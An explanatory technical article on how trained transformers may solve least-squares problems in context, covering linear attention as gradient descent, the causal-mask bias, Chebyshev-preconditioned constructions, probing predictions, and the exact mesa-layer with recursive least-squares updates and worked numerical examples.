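# Least-squares solvers inside trained transformers: multi-layer reconstructions and the mesa-layer

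## What does it mean for a transformer to solve a least-squares problem while it reads?

A transformer is a type of neural network for processing sequences, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it the standard architecture for building large language models. An autoregressive transformer predicts each next item of a sequence from the items before it. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the prediction error. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model's predictions often still improve as it reads further into a sequence. This improvement is called in-context learning, and according to an explainer from ICLR Blogposts (2024), it was first observed in large language models around the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

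A transformer's weights are fixed while it reads a sequence, so whatever it picks up from that sequence must be held in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads. Researchers have proposed that some small transformers use their activations to fit a linear model, by least squares, to the part of the sequence they have read, and then use that model to predict the next item. All of this would have to happen in a single forward pass, in which the input goes through the layers once to produce predictions.

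### Attention with and without the softmax

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In the experiments discussed here, it is a vector of real numbers, with ten entries in the basic task. A standard model first maps each token to a longer vector, its embedding. Every position in the sequence then has a running vector, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself but lets later layers use what earlier layers have added. The prediction comes from the running vector after the last layer.

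Most transformers alternate two types of layer. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position t, it scores t and each earlier position by taking the dot product of the query at t with the key at that position. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. A final matrix transforms this sum, and the result is added to the vector at t. An attention layer usually contains several of these units, called heads, which run in parallel.

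A causal mask excludes positions after t. Without the mask, as *Lecture Transformer Architecture* (2026) points out, the model could look ahead during training at the tokens it has to predict. The mask also means that one forward pass yields a separate prediction at every position, each based only on the tokens up to that position.

Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. When one score stands well above the rest, it takes nearly all the weight, and the head in effect copies from a single position. Linear attention omits the softmax, so that the head multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the products. The sum then allows a regrouping:

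output(t) = [ Σ v(i) k(i)ᵀ ] q(t), with the sum over all i ≤ t.

The bracket is a matrix, and the layer applies it to the current query. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) treats it as a weight matrix that the network generates from keys and values as it reads. Interest in linear attention was originally practical. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) proposed a version of it, with an extra transformation of queries and keys, because its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. Linear attention is relevant here because a matrix built from sums of products is also central to linear regression.

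### Least squares, gradient descent and conditioning

Take a set of pairs of vectors, each with an input x(i) and a target y(i), and look for a matrix Φ that carries every input close to its target. Least squares picks the Φ with the smallest total squared error. This can go wrong when data are scarce: with fewer pairs than input dimensions, many matrices fit perfectly, and with noisy targets a perfect fit follows the noise. Regularized least squares therefore adds a penalty on the size of Φ and minimises

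½ Σ ‖y(i) − Φ x(i)‖² + (1/2λ) ‖Φ‖²,

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. The solution has a closed formula:

Φ̂ = [ Σ y(i) x(i)ᵀ ] [ G + I/λ ]⁻¹, where G = Σ x(i) x(i)ᵀ and I is the identity matrix.

The first bracket has the same form as the matrix in linear attention, with targets as values and inputs as keys. The Gram matrix G measures how much the inputs have varied in each direction.

Gradient descent approaches the same solution in steps. It starts from some Φ and repeatedly moves in the direction in which the error falls fastest, with each move scaled by a number η, the learning rate. If Φ starts at zero, the first step gives η Σ y(i) x(i)ᵀ, as *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows for targets that are single numbers. One gradient step therefore matches the first bracket of the formula but uses the number η in place of the exact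 solution's inverse matrix. This substitution causes little error if the inputs vary about equally in all directions, but can cause a large error otherwise.

*Why Momentum Really Works* repeats the familiar comparison of gradient descent to a man walking down a hill. Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the Gram matrix is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. Without the penalty, the hillside is then a long narrow valley, curved 100 times more sharply across than along. The walker needs a small η, or he will overshoot the valley floor and climb the opposite wall. With η = 1/100, he reaches the floor in one step, but each step along the floor covers only 1% of the remaining distance, so he needs about 460 steps to cover 99% of the distance to the lowest point. The ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, here 100, is its condition number. Ma (2026), in *MIT 18.065*, calls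 a problem ill-conditioned when the curvature differs this dramatically between directions. A preconditioner is a transformation that makes the valley rounder. Here, dividing the first coordinate of every input by 10 makes both curvatures 1, and a single step with η = 1 then reaches the bottom.

This matters for transformers because they have few layers. If each attention layer performed one plain gradient step, a seven-layer model could take seven steps, far short of 460. Gradient descent can therefore explain how the layers solve least-squares problems only if it is preconditioned or the data are well conditioned.

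### Three synthetic tasks

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich released the central study of this subject in September 2023 and revised it in October 2024. They worked with artificial data far simpler than language. In a talk in December 2023, von Oswald (2023), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, called the setting "very, very toyish". In the basic task every sequence follows a linear rule:

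s(t+1) = W s(t) + noise.

Here s(t) is the observation at time t, a vector of ten numbers, and W is a ten-by-ten matrix. The first observation is random. W is orthogonal, meaning it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so repeated multiplication by W doesn't make the observations grow or shrink. Most experiments on this task use sequences of 50 observations. The transformer predicts each next observation, and the training loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the actual observation, summed over the sequence.

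The generator draws a new random W for every sequence, so base optimization, the ordinary training process, cannot store the W for a new sequence in the weights. If W were always the same, it could, and the model could compute W s(t) from the current observation alone. Since −W is as likely as W, the best guess from the current observation alone is zero. Storing matrices from earlier sequences would not help much either, because ten-by-ten orthogonal matrices have 45 degrees of freedom and the chance that a new one nearly matches an earlier one is negligible. To improve on a guess of zero, the model has to extract information about W from earlier observations in the same sequence.

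The model could use a method other than least squares. For instance, it could search for the earlier observation most similar to the current one and repeat whatever came next. Regularized least squares is also not quite the ideal method here, although von Oswald presented it in the talk as the known ground truth for the task. Its penalty favors small matrices in general and doesn't use the fact that W is orthogonal. A predictor that used this fact could do better early in a sequence. Researchers have to test which method a trained model uses.

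The same study includes two harder variants. In the partially observed task, a hidden state h(t) of 15 numbers follows the linear rule, and the model receives only s(t) = C h(t) plus noise, a vector of five numbers. The generator also redraws the random matrix C for every sequence. Five numbers are not enough to determine fifteen, so the current observation would not suffice for a good prediction even if W and C were known. Without noise, three consecutive observations stacked into one vector generally do suffice, and the rule that leads from one stack to the next is again linear. Least squares therefore still applies, provided an earlier part of the network has built the stacks.

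In the nonlinear task, the model observes the whole state, but the state passes through a nonlinear function g, a small MLP, before W acts on it: s(t+1) = W g(s(t)) + noise. W changes from sequence to sequence, while g stays the same. A network that had stored a good approximation of g in its weights could first apply it to each observation, which would leave a linear problem.

### The hypothesis

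For the basic task the hypothesis runs as follows. When the model has read up to position t, the forward pass has paired each observation with its successor, as if a window two items wide had slid along the sequence. The pairs define an in-context objective, a squared-error loss that depends only on the sequence so far:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s(i+1) − Φ s(i)‖² + (1/2λ) ‖Φ‖², with the sum over i from 1 to t−1.

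Further layers then use gradient information to reduce this loss, and the model outputs Φ̂ s(t), the fitted map applied to the current observation. Φ̂ is only implicit in the activations, not stored in the weights, and it changes from position to position because each new observation adds a pair. Von Oswald remarked that an exact solution at every position would take one matrix inversion per time step, all within a single forward pass.

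For example, in one dimension W can only be 1 or −1. If W is −1, the noise is negligible, λ is 1, and the sequence begins 2, −2, then there is one pair, with input 2 and target −2, and the Gram matrix is 4. Regularized least squares gives Φ̂ = −4/(4+1) = −0.8 and predicts 1.6 for the next observation, whose actual value is 2. With this second pair, the Gram matrix grows to 8 and Φ̂ becomes −8/9, or about −0.89. The fit approaches −1 as the sequence continues. One gradient step from zero with η = 0.2 also gives −0.8 after the first pair, but it gives −1.6 after the second because it doesn't divide by the growing Gram matrix. Least squares doesn't use the fact that W must be 1 or −1, which would have been enough to predict 2 after the first pair.

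The hypothesis is about how the transformer computes its predictions as well as what it predicts. A network could produce much the same predictions by some other computation, so a match between its errors and those of least squares is only part of the evidence. Its weights and activations must also fit the hypothesis.

In mesa-optimization, the training that sets a model's weights (the base optimization) causes the model to carry out an optimization process of its own. The papers therefore call the in-context objective the mesa-objective, although it is debatable whether fitting a linear map is enough to justify the name.

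The idea grew out of a December 2022 result by the same group, who trained transformers on sequences of regression examples, each ending with an input whose target the model had to predict. A single linear attention layer trained on this task learned to match one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the examples. Deeper models outperformed plain gradient descent by using what the group called an iterative curvature correction, a form of preconditioning. In 2023, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* proved that, on linear regression data, the single linear attention layer with the lowest possible training loss implements one gradient step. Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*, proved a version in which the best layer also preconditions the step, based on the distribution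 of the inputs and the variance caused by having too few examples.

In those experiments, each token held an input together with its target, so the regression problem was already set up for the network, and the training loss measured error on exactly that problem. In next-token training, the network receives only a sequence of observations, each of which is the target for the previous one and the input for predicting the next. The network has to form the input-target pairs itself and make a new prediction at every position from a growing set of them. This is a stronger test and closer to how language models learn, but the difference may be smaller than the change of objective suggests, because when the data follow a linear rule, the next-token loss at each position is still a regression loss.

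## How could a stack of attention layers compute the solution?

Linear attention multiplies vectors and adds up the products. Least squares also requires inverting a matrix, which no single operation in the layer can do. The central study, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), shows that linear attention with hand-set weights can still approximate the solution. Its one-step construction makes a single layer perform one gradient step, and its preconditioning construction makes a stack of layers approximate the full regularized least-squares prediction.

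### One layer, one gradient step

The one-step construction assumes tokens that already hold more than one observation. The token at position t has three slots, each as long as an observation:

e(t) = [ Φ₀ s(t), s(t), s(t−1) ].

Φ₀ is an initial guess at the linear map, stored in the weights and the same for every sequence. The prediction slot therefore starts with a guess at s(t+1). The other two slots form a completed training pair, with input s(t−1) and target s(t).

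The weights select from these slots as follows:

- The key at position i is s(i−1), the input of the pair stored there.
- The query at position t is s(t), the input whose successor the model has to predict.
- The value at position i is η (s(i) − Φ₀ s(i−1)), the error of the initial guess on the stored pair, multiplied by the learning rate.

The layer multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query, sums the results and adds the sum to the prediction slot:

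change(t) = η Σ (s(i) − Φ₀ s(i−1)) s(i−1)ᵀ s(t), with the sum over i from 2 to t.

Without its penalty term, the in-context objective L has the gradient ∇L(Φ₀) = −Σ (s(i) − Φ₀ s(i−1)) s(i−1)ᵀ. The change therefore equals −η ∇L(Φ₀) s(t), and the prediction slot now contains (Φ₀ − η ∇L(Φ₀)) s(t), which is the prediction after one gradient step on the map Φ₀. The layer produces this prediction without writing out the updated map.

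The step is full-batch because the sum includes every pair seen so far. One layer takes this step at every position in parallel. In a sequence of 50 observations, position 10 sums over 9 pairs and position 50 over 49, so the layer takes 49 gradient steps, each on its own objective. The causal mask doesn't interfere with this, and position t can include itself in the sum because the pair it stores contains only observations already seen.

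We can check this on the one-dimensional sequence from the previous section, which begins 2, −2. With Φ₀ = 0 and η = 0.2, the second position has key 2, query −2 and value −0.4. The score is −4 and the output is 1.6, the same prediction as before.

A single linear attention layer can do no better on regression data than one step of gradient descent (see the previous section). *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that such a layer can take several steps if the model writes intermediate results into the sequence and reads them back. A transformer that has to predict immediately needs more layers to take more steps.

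### Why repeating the layer does not give gradient descent

The obvious plan is to stack copies of this layer and get one gradient step from each. Under a causal mask it fails.

After the first layer, each position t has its own implicit map, Φ(t). A second gradient step at t requires this map's error, s(i) − Φ(t) s(i−1), for every i up to t. But the layer computes the value at position i only once, from token i, and every later position uses that same value. Φ(t) depends on observations after i, which the mask hides from position i, so the value at i can at best contain the error of Φ(i), which is based on a shorter context.

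Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, worked out the consequences for regression examples in which each token holds an input x(i) and its target y(i). Apart from the scaling of η, each further layer performs the update

Φ(t) ← Φ(t) + η Σ (y(i) − Φ(i) x(i)) x(i)ᵀ, with the sum over i ≤ t.

Ordinary gradient descent would have Φ(t) in place of Φ(i) inside the sum.

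Suppose the example sequence continues as 2, −2, 2, with η = 0.1 and Φ₀ = 0. After one layer, the map is −0.4 at the second position and −0.8 at the third. A true second gradient step at the third position would give −0.96. The stacked layer corrects the earlier pair as if the map were still −0.4, so it gives −1.12 and overshoots the correct value of −1.

If the examples can all attend to one another, every position shares one map, and stacking does give ordinary gradient descent, which converges to the least-squares solution. With the mask, as Ding and colleagues proved, an infinitely deep stack converges to a different set of maps, which obey

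Φ(t) = Φ(t−1) + (y(t) − Φ(t−1) x(t)) x(t)ᵀ / ‖x(t)‖².

This is online gradient descent, which goes through the examples once and adjusts the map to each in turn. Here each adjustment is just large enough to fit the newest example exactly, even if that worsens the fit on earlier ones. If the targets are noisy, the map follows the noise in the latest pair. This method doesn't shrink its steps over time to average the noise out, as online methods normally do.

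The mask can increase the error substantially even without noise. Ding and colleagues ran the hand-set layers on noise-free regression problems with 16-dimensional inputs and 40 examples, where 16 examples are enough to determine the answer. Without the mask, the error on new inputs fell by a constant factor per layer. With it, the error stayed above 0.1 however many layers they added. Even with infinitely many layers, the masked version needed more than 100 examples to bring the error below 0.01, and it did worse when the inputs were not centered on zero. Adjusting the learning rate to the number of examples visible at each position made convergence even slower. They also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on this kind of problem. Their best masked model had an error of 0.016, against 0.0025 for the best unmasked one, so training reduced the mask's effect but did not remove it.

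The bias matters less for some sequences. *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Sander and Peyré, 2024) studies noise-free sequences that follow an orthogonal rule, as in the basic task. It constructs a transformer that runs a causal iteration of this kind and proves that the transformer's prediction error vanishes as the sequence grows, exponentially fast for almost every rule and starting point. Each new observation removes the map's error in one direction, much as in Kaczmarz's 1937 method for solving linear equations.

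How fast this works depends on how much successive observations differ in direction. If the rule is a rotation of the plane by 90 degrees, two pairs are enough. If the rotation is 10 degrees, successive observations are nearly parallel, and the error in the map shrinks by only 1.5% per observation. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 150 observations, whereas least squares recovers either rotation exactly from two pairs. The proof also doesn't cover noise. Repeating the one-step layer is therefore a poor explanation for a model that predicts about as well as least squares after a few dozen noisy observations.

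### Changing the query instead of the map

The preconditioning construction avoids the problem by leaving the map alone. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the past inputs s(1) to s(t−1), and let Y hold their successors s(2) to s(t). The regularized least-squares prediction is

Φ̂ s(t) = Y Xᵀ A⁻¹ s(t), where A = X Xᵀ + I/λ.

X Xᵀ is the Gram matrix. The formula can be evaluated from right to left, by multiplying the current observation s(t) by A⁻¹ and then multiplying the result by Y Xᵀ. A layer that takes one gradient step with Φ₀ = 0 and η = 1 applies Y Xᵀ to its query. If earlier layers have replaced the query s(t) with A⁻¹ s(t), that step gives the exact solution.

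The earlier layers thus have to solve the equation A x = s(t) for x. (From here on, x without an index stands for the current estimate of A⁻¹ s(t), not for an input.) Solving it by iteration requires multiplying x by A again and again, and linear attention can do that:

X Xᵀ x = Σ s(i−1) [ s(i−1)ᵀ x ], with the sum over i from 2 to t.

The previous observation serves as both key and value, and the query is x. The remaining part of A x is x/λ, which requires no information from other positions.

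This arrangement is compatible with the causal mask because the keys and values are raw observations, which stay the same from layer to layer. Position t uses only its own estimate, so the estimates at earlier positions, which draw on fewer observations, never enter its sum. For this to work, the raw observations must keep their own slots. If the last layer's keys also carried the factor A⁻¹, the inverse would appear twice in the result.

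For the whole procedure, it is convenient to give each token four slots: the current estimate, the previous estimate, s(t) and s(t−1). Only the fastest of the iterations below needs the previous estimate. Terms that involve only the token's own slots need extra handling, and von Oswald and colleagues say several arrangements would work. For example, the next layer's query weights could read a weighted mixture of the slots.

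### From the Neumann series to Chebyshev iteration

For a number a between 0 and 2, 1/a equals the infinite sum 1 + (1−a) + (1−a)² + …. The Neumann series is the same identity for matrices:

A⁻¹ s = s + (I − A) s + (I − A)² s + …

Cutting the series off after a number of terms gives an approximation, which a simple recursion computes from x = 0:

x ← s + (I − A) x.

Each application adds one term and requires one attention layer, except the first, which needs no layer because it gives x = s, which the token already contains.

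In the Methods section of von Oswald and colleagues, this recursion is misprinted as x ← x + (I − A) x. An appendix on training the exact one-layer solver derives the correct form. For A = 0.1 and s = 1, the correct recursion converges to 10. Starting from 1, it reaches about 5.2 after six steps. The misprinted version multiplies x by 1.9 at every step, so it reaches about 47 after six steps and keeps growing. The term s is also missing from the momentum version below it, and the weight matrices given for this layer have their slots swapped, so they would update the previous observation instead of the estimate. With these errors corrected, the construction works as the proposition states.

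The series converges only if every eigenvalue of A lies strictly between 0 and 2. The regularization keeps them above 0, but in practice they easily exceed 2. In the basic task, an observation has ten entries, each with a variance of about 1, so every pair adds about 10 to the sum of the ten eigenvalues. After 49 pairs, the eigenvalues average about 49. The appendix notes that the matrix has to be rescaled first.

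Richardson iteration builds the rescaling into the recursion:

x ← x + α (s − A x).

The term in brackets measures how far x is from solving the equation, and α is a step size. *Acceleration methods for fixed point iterations* (Saad, 2025) describes a general scheme of this form, in which each step adds a multiple of a quantity that is zero at the solution. Setting α = 1 gives the Neumann recursion, and the method converges for any positive α below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. In a transformer, α is part of the weights, so the same step size has to work for both short and long contexts, even though A grows along the sequence.

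Richardson iteration is gradient descent with x as the unknown. Taking k steps of it and then applying Y Xᵀ gives the same prediction as k ordinary gradient steps on the regularized objective, starting from a map of zero and with the same step size. So far the construction has removed the bias due to the mask, but it has not made the solver faster. The word "preconditioning" can mislead because the layers must compute the preconditioner A⁻¹ by an iteration that is slow when A has a large condition number.

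Chebyshev iteration is what makes it faster. It adds a momentum term, which continues part of the previous move, and changes both coefficients from step to step:

x ← x + α(k) (s − A x) + β(k) (x − x_previous).

The coefficients depend only on lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues. A network could therefore store suitable coefficients in the weights of successive layers and use them on every sequence whose eigenvalues fall within the bounds. According to *Acceleration Methods* (2021), no method that uses only gradients has a better worst case for quadratic problems with eigenvalues in a known interval.

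### How much six steps achieve

Suppose A has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, so its condition number is 10. A Richardson step multiplies the error in the direction of an eigenvalue a by 1 − αa. With α = 1, one step removes the error in the direction of eigenvalue 1, but each step leaves 90% of the error in the other direction. The best fixed step size is α = 2/(1 + 0.1), or about 1.82. It overshoots in the first direction and undershoots in the second, and each step shrinks both errors to 82% of their previous size.

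Chebyshev iteration also starts with a step size of 1.82. It then uses 2.73 with a momentum coefficient of 0.50, followed by 2.43 with 0.34, and settles near 2.31 and 0.27. *Super-Acceleration with Cyclical Step-sizes* (2021) gives a formula for the error after k steps, which in this case is 1/T(k), where T(k) is the k-th Chebyshev polynomial evaluated at (1 + 0.1)/(1 − 0.1). For k = 6, T(k) is about 25.4, so the error is about 0.04.

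| Steps from x = 0 | Plain Neumann | Best fixed step | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Each entry is the largest fraction of the initial error that remains in either direction. It is also an upper limit for any matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between 0.1 and 1. If the eigenvalues were known to be exactly 1 and 0.1, two steps of sizes 1 and 10 would give the exact answer. But the same weights are used for every sequence, and the eigenvalues vary, so the weights can only suit a range of eigenvalues.

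The advantage of Chebyshev iteration grows with the condition number κ. In the long run, each step multiplies the error by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), according to *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step* (2020), compared with (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) for the best fixed step. In the valley from the previous section, where κ was 100, the best fixed step would cut the walker's 460 steps to about 230, and Chebyshev iteration would cut them to 27. That is still too many for a seven-layer model, since seven Chebyshev steps would leave up to 46% of the error. The construction can therefore explain accurate predictions by shallow models only when the condition number is moderate.

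In the basic task, the matrix to be inverted is often poorly conditioned. An orthogonal W rotates vectors within a set of fixed planes, so apart from noise, every observation has the same share in each plane as the first. A plane that contains little of the first observation therefore stays poorly covered throughout the sequence. As a result, condition numbers of ten or more are common, and reading further doesn't bring them down to 1. Regularization helps by adding 1/λ to every eigenvalue, which reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest.

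### Other solvers are possible

All of this proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show whether training finds them. Transformers can also compute least squares in other ways.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) gives an example that involves no iteration. The task is to fit a straight line to pairs of numbers. The least-squares slope is C/V, where C is the covariance of inputs and targets and V is the variance of the inputs. One linear attention layer subtracts the means, and another computes C and V. Layer normalization, a standard component that divides a vector by its own standard deviation, then performs the division. The weights are set so that this standard deviation depends mainly on V, so normalization divides the entry containing C by V. Two layers give the solution almost exactly. The method relies on having only one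 input variable, because with several the division becomes a matrix inverse.

Hagiwara thinks it is still unclear whether trained transformers learn the gradient-descent solvers that researchers have built by hand. In one experiment a trained model did use the division method, but it was trained to output the least-squares estimate itself, with a penalty that pushed its weights toward zero, and neither condition holds in ordinary next-token training.

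### What an observer should find

The preconditioning construction makes specific predictions about the inside of a trained model. Researchers can check many of them with a linear probe, a linear decoder trained to read a chosen quantity from the model's activations.

| Stage | What the construction computes | What an observer should find |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer, given plain observations | Places s(t−1) beside s(t) | A probe at position t recovers the previous observation, but not much older ones |
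| Middle layers | Move x from s(t) toward A⁻¹ s(t) | A probe for A⁻¹ s(t) becomes more accurate with each layer |
| Last attention layer | Applies Y Xᵀ to x | A probe can now recover the next observation, s(t+1) |
| Output | An approximate least-squares prediction | At every position, the error resembles that of a few solver steps and approaches the exact solution as models get deeper |

The copying in the first row, which forms the input-target pairs, is called token binding. Sander and Peyré proved that one softmax attention layer with two heads, followed by a feedforward layer, can form such pairs to any desired accuracy if it has information about positions. The partially observed task requires stacked observations, so the probe should recover several earlier observations there.

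The construction also predicts that in the later layers, the product of the key and query matrices and the product of the value and output matrices should each consist of blocks, one for each pair of slots, with each block either zero or a multiple of the identity matrix. The prediction concerns the products because linear attention depends on these matrices only through them, so very different individual matrices can implement the same layer. In a softmax model, attention after the first layer should behave almost linearly.

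The probe for A⁻¹ s(t) needs a baseline. When A is close to a multiple of the identity, A⁻¹ s(t) is nearly proportional to s(t), which the token contains from the start, so a probe could succeed even if the model had computed nothing. The relevant evidence is how much the probe improves from layer to layer.

In the strict preconditioning construction, the middle layers transform the query using only X Xᵀ, which does not contain information about which observation followed which. A linear probe should therefore find almost nothing about s(t+1) until the last layer applies Y Xᵀ. Repeated gradient steps on the map would instead improve the prediction gradually. Von Oswald and colleagues expected gradual improvement on both probes. A trained model that shows this pattern is combining preconditioning with gradient steps on the map.

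Finally, if the later layers only approximate a least-squares solution, replacing them all with the mesa-layer, which computes that solution exactly, should lower the prediction error or at least not raise it.

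## How does the mesa-layer compute the solution exactly?

The preconditioning construction needs many layers because it approximates the inverse matrix iteratively. Von Oswald and colleagues also designed the mesa-layer, an attention layer that computes the inverse directly. It gives in one step the prediction that the construction would reach only with infinitely many layers.

### Definition and closed form

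Each head of a mesa-layer computes keys, values and queries in the same way as any other attention head. At position t it then solves a regularized least-squares problem:

Φ̂(t) is the matrix Φ that minimizes ½ Σ ‖v(i) − Φ k(i)‖² + (1/2λ) ‖Φ‖², with the sum over all i ≤ t.

The head outputs Φ̂(t) q(t). The keys are the regression inputs, the values are the targets, and the query is a test input whose target the head predicts. The only parameter that linear attention lacks is λ, which base optimization adjusts separately for each head.

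In the basic task, an earlier layer first forms the input-target pairs. The mesa-layer's weights can then produce the same keys and queries as in the one-step construction, with s(i) as the value. With these weights, the head minimizes the in-context objective L and outputs the least-squares prediction of s(t+1).

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, the paper that later scaled the layer to language models, derive the solution step by step. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

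Φ/λ − Σ (v(i) − Φ k(i)) k(i)ᵀ = 0.

Moving everything that contains Φ to one side gives Φ [ Σ k(i) k(i)ᵀ + I/λ ] = Σ v(i) k(i)ᵀ, and therefore

Φ̂(t) = [ Σ v(i) k(i)ᵀ ] R(t), where R(t) = [ Σ k(i) k(i)ᵀ + I/λ ]⁻¹.

The penalty guarantees that the inverse exists. Since the first bracket is the matrix from linear attention, a mesa-layer head is a linear attention head with R(t) q(t) as its query instead of q(t). This is the same change of query as in the preconditioning construction, but without the iteration.

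### Updating the inverse

Inverting an n-by-n matrix takes on the order of n³ operations, which is a lot to repeat at every position. But the matrix inside the inverse changes very little from one position to the next. It only gains the product k kᵀ of the newest key with itself. For this case there is a shortcut, the Sherman-Morrison formula:

R(t) = R(t−1) − R(t−1) k kᵀ R(t−1) / (1 + kᵀ R(t−1) k), with k = k(t).

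To derive it, write R for R(t−1) and u for R k. We want the inverse of R⁻¹ + k kᵀ, and we can look for it in the form R − c u uᵀ with some number c. Multiplying the two matrices gives

I + (1 − c − c kᵀu) k uᵀ,

which equals the identity if c = 1/(1 + kᵀu). Putting this c back gives the formula. Before the first pair the matrix to invert is just I/λ, so the recursion starts from R(0) = λI. Each update takes on the order of n² operations. The method as a whole is recursive least squares, for which von Oswald and colleagues cite Gauss (1821).

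The fitted map has a similar recursion. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, state it in a more general form, which without their extra weighting factors becomes

Φ̂(t) = Φ̂(t−1) + (v − Φ̂(t−1) k) gᵀ, with g = R(t−1) k / (1 + kᵀ R(t−1) k).

The term in brackets is the old map's error on the new pair. The gain vector g determines how the correction changes the map. R is large in directions where earlier keys varied little, so the correction changes the map mostly in those directions and largely preserves what earlier pairs have already determined.

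### An example by hand

Let λ = 1, and let the head receive two pairs. The first has key (1, 0) and value 2, and the second has key (1, 1) and value 3. Semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

The recursion starts from R(0) = [1, 0; 0, 1]. For the first key, R(0) k = (1, 0) and the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2, so

R(1) = [1, 0; 0, 1] − ½ [1, 0; 0, 0] = [0.5, 0; 0, 1].

The gain is (0.5, 0) and the error is 2, which makes the map (1, 0). For the second key, R(1) k = (0.5, 1) and the denominator is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so

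R(2) = [0.5, 0; 0, 1] − [0.1, 0.2; 0.2, 0.4] = [0.4, −0.2; −0.2, 0.6].

The map (1, 0) predicts 1 for the second key, so the error is again 2. The gain is (0.2, 0.4), and the new map is (1, 0) + 2 × (0.2, 0.4) = (1.4, 0.8). The closed formula gives the same map. The sum of values times keys is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3), and multiplying it by R(2) gives (1.4, 0.8).

For the query (1, 1), the head predicts 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.2, although it has just received the value 3 for this key. The difference comes from the penalty on large entries. The map (2, 1) would fit both pairs exactly, but its entries are larger. With λ = 1, the total of error and penalty is 2.5 for (2, 1) and 1.8 for (1.4, 0.8).

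We can also read the result as attention. The changed query is R(2) q = (0.2, 0.4). Its dot products with the two keys, 0.2 and 0.6, are the attention weights, so the prediction is 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. The table shows how these weights depend on λ.

| Setting | Fitted map | Weights on the values 2 and 3 | Prediction for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (5, 3) | 1 and 2 | 8 |
| λ = 0.01 | (0.049, 0.029) | 0.010 and 0.020 | 0.078 |
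| λ = 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | 0.2 and 0.6 | 2.2 |
| λ = 100 | (1.99, 1.00) | 0.010 and 0.990 | 2.99 |
| λ without limit | (2, 1) | 0 and 1 | 3 |

With a very large λ, the penalty vanishes and the head retrieves the stored value exactly. With a very small λ, the term I/λ dominates the Gram matrix, so R is close to λI and the head computes linear attention multiplied by λ. Von Oswald and colleagues write that the mesa-layer becomes linear attention as λ goes to zero, but the output also goes to zero, so the two layers match only if other weights undo the scaling. *Exploring the Space of Key-Value-Query Models with Intention* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2023) includes this qualification in its version of the result.

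### What the layer costs

When the model predicts one item at a time, a mesa-layer head stores only two matrices, R(t) and the sum of values times keys. If keys and values have ten numbers each, the two matrices hold 200 numbers in total, regardless of sequence length. A softmax head stores every key and value, which comes to 1,000 numbers after 50 observations. According to von Oswald and colleagues, the mesa-layer needs two more vector-matrix products and two more vector-vector products per position than standard attention.

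Training is harder because base optimization works backwards through the computation to find how the loss depends on the weights, which requires the intermediate results. Standard software would store R(t) for every position. For a sequence of 2,048 tokens and keys of 128 numbers, that is about 34 million numbers per head, 128 times as many as the keys contain.

Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this by storing only the last inverse and running the Sherman-Morrison formula in reverse:

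R(t−1) = R(t) + R(t) k kᵀ R(t) / (1 − kᵀ R(t) k).

In the example, R(2) k = (0.2, 0.4) and the denominator is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The added term is [0.1, 0.2; 0.2, 0.4], which restores R(1) = [0.5, 0; 0, 1]. The backward pass reconstructs each inverse when needed and then discards it. Rounding makes this slightly less accurate than storing the inverses. If λ is large and a key points in a new direction, the denominator is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies rounding errors.

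The reverse recursion saves memory, but the layer still has to compute its updates one after another, which is its main drawback. Each R(t) depends on R(t−1), so a training sequence of 2,048 tokens takes 2,048 consecutive updates forwards and as many again backwards. Softmax and linear attention can process all positions of a training sequence at once, which suits modern chips. To make this possible for the mesa-layer, the original paper also describes a parallel version that approximates R(t) q(t) with a truncated Neumann series. This amounts to running the preconditioning construction inside a single layer, and the result is no longer exact. *MesaNet* also replaces the recursion to allow parallel training, but it uses another iterative solver, the conjugate gradient method.

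González-Martínez and colleagues use recursive least squares across the layers of a network, instead of across the positions of a sequence, to store the outputs of earlier layers and retrieve them in later ones. The layers have to run one after another anyway, so an update that only works in sequence doesn't reduce parallelism.

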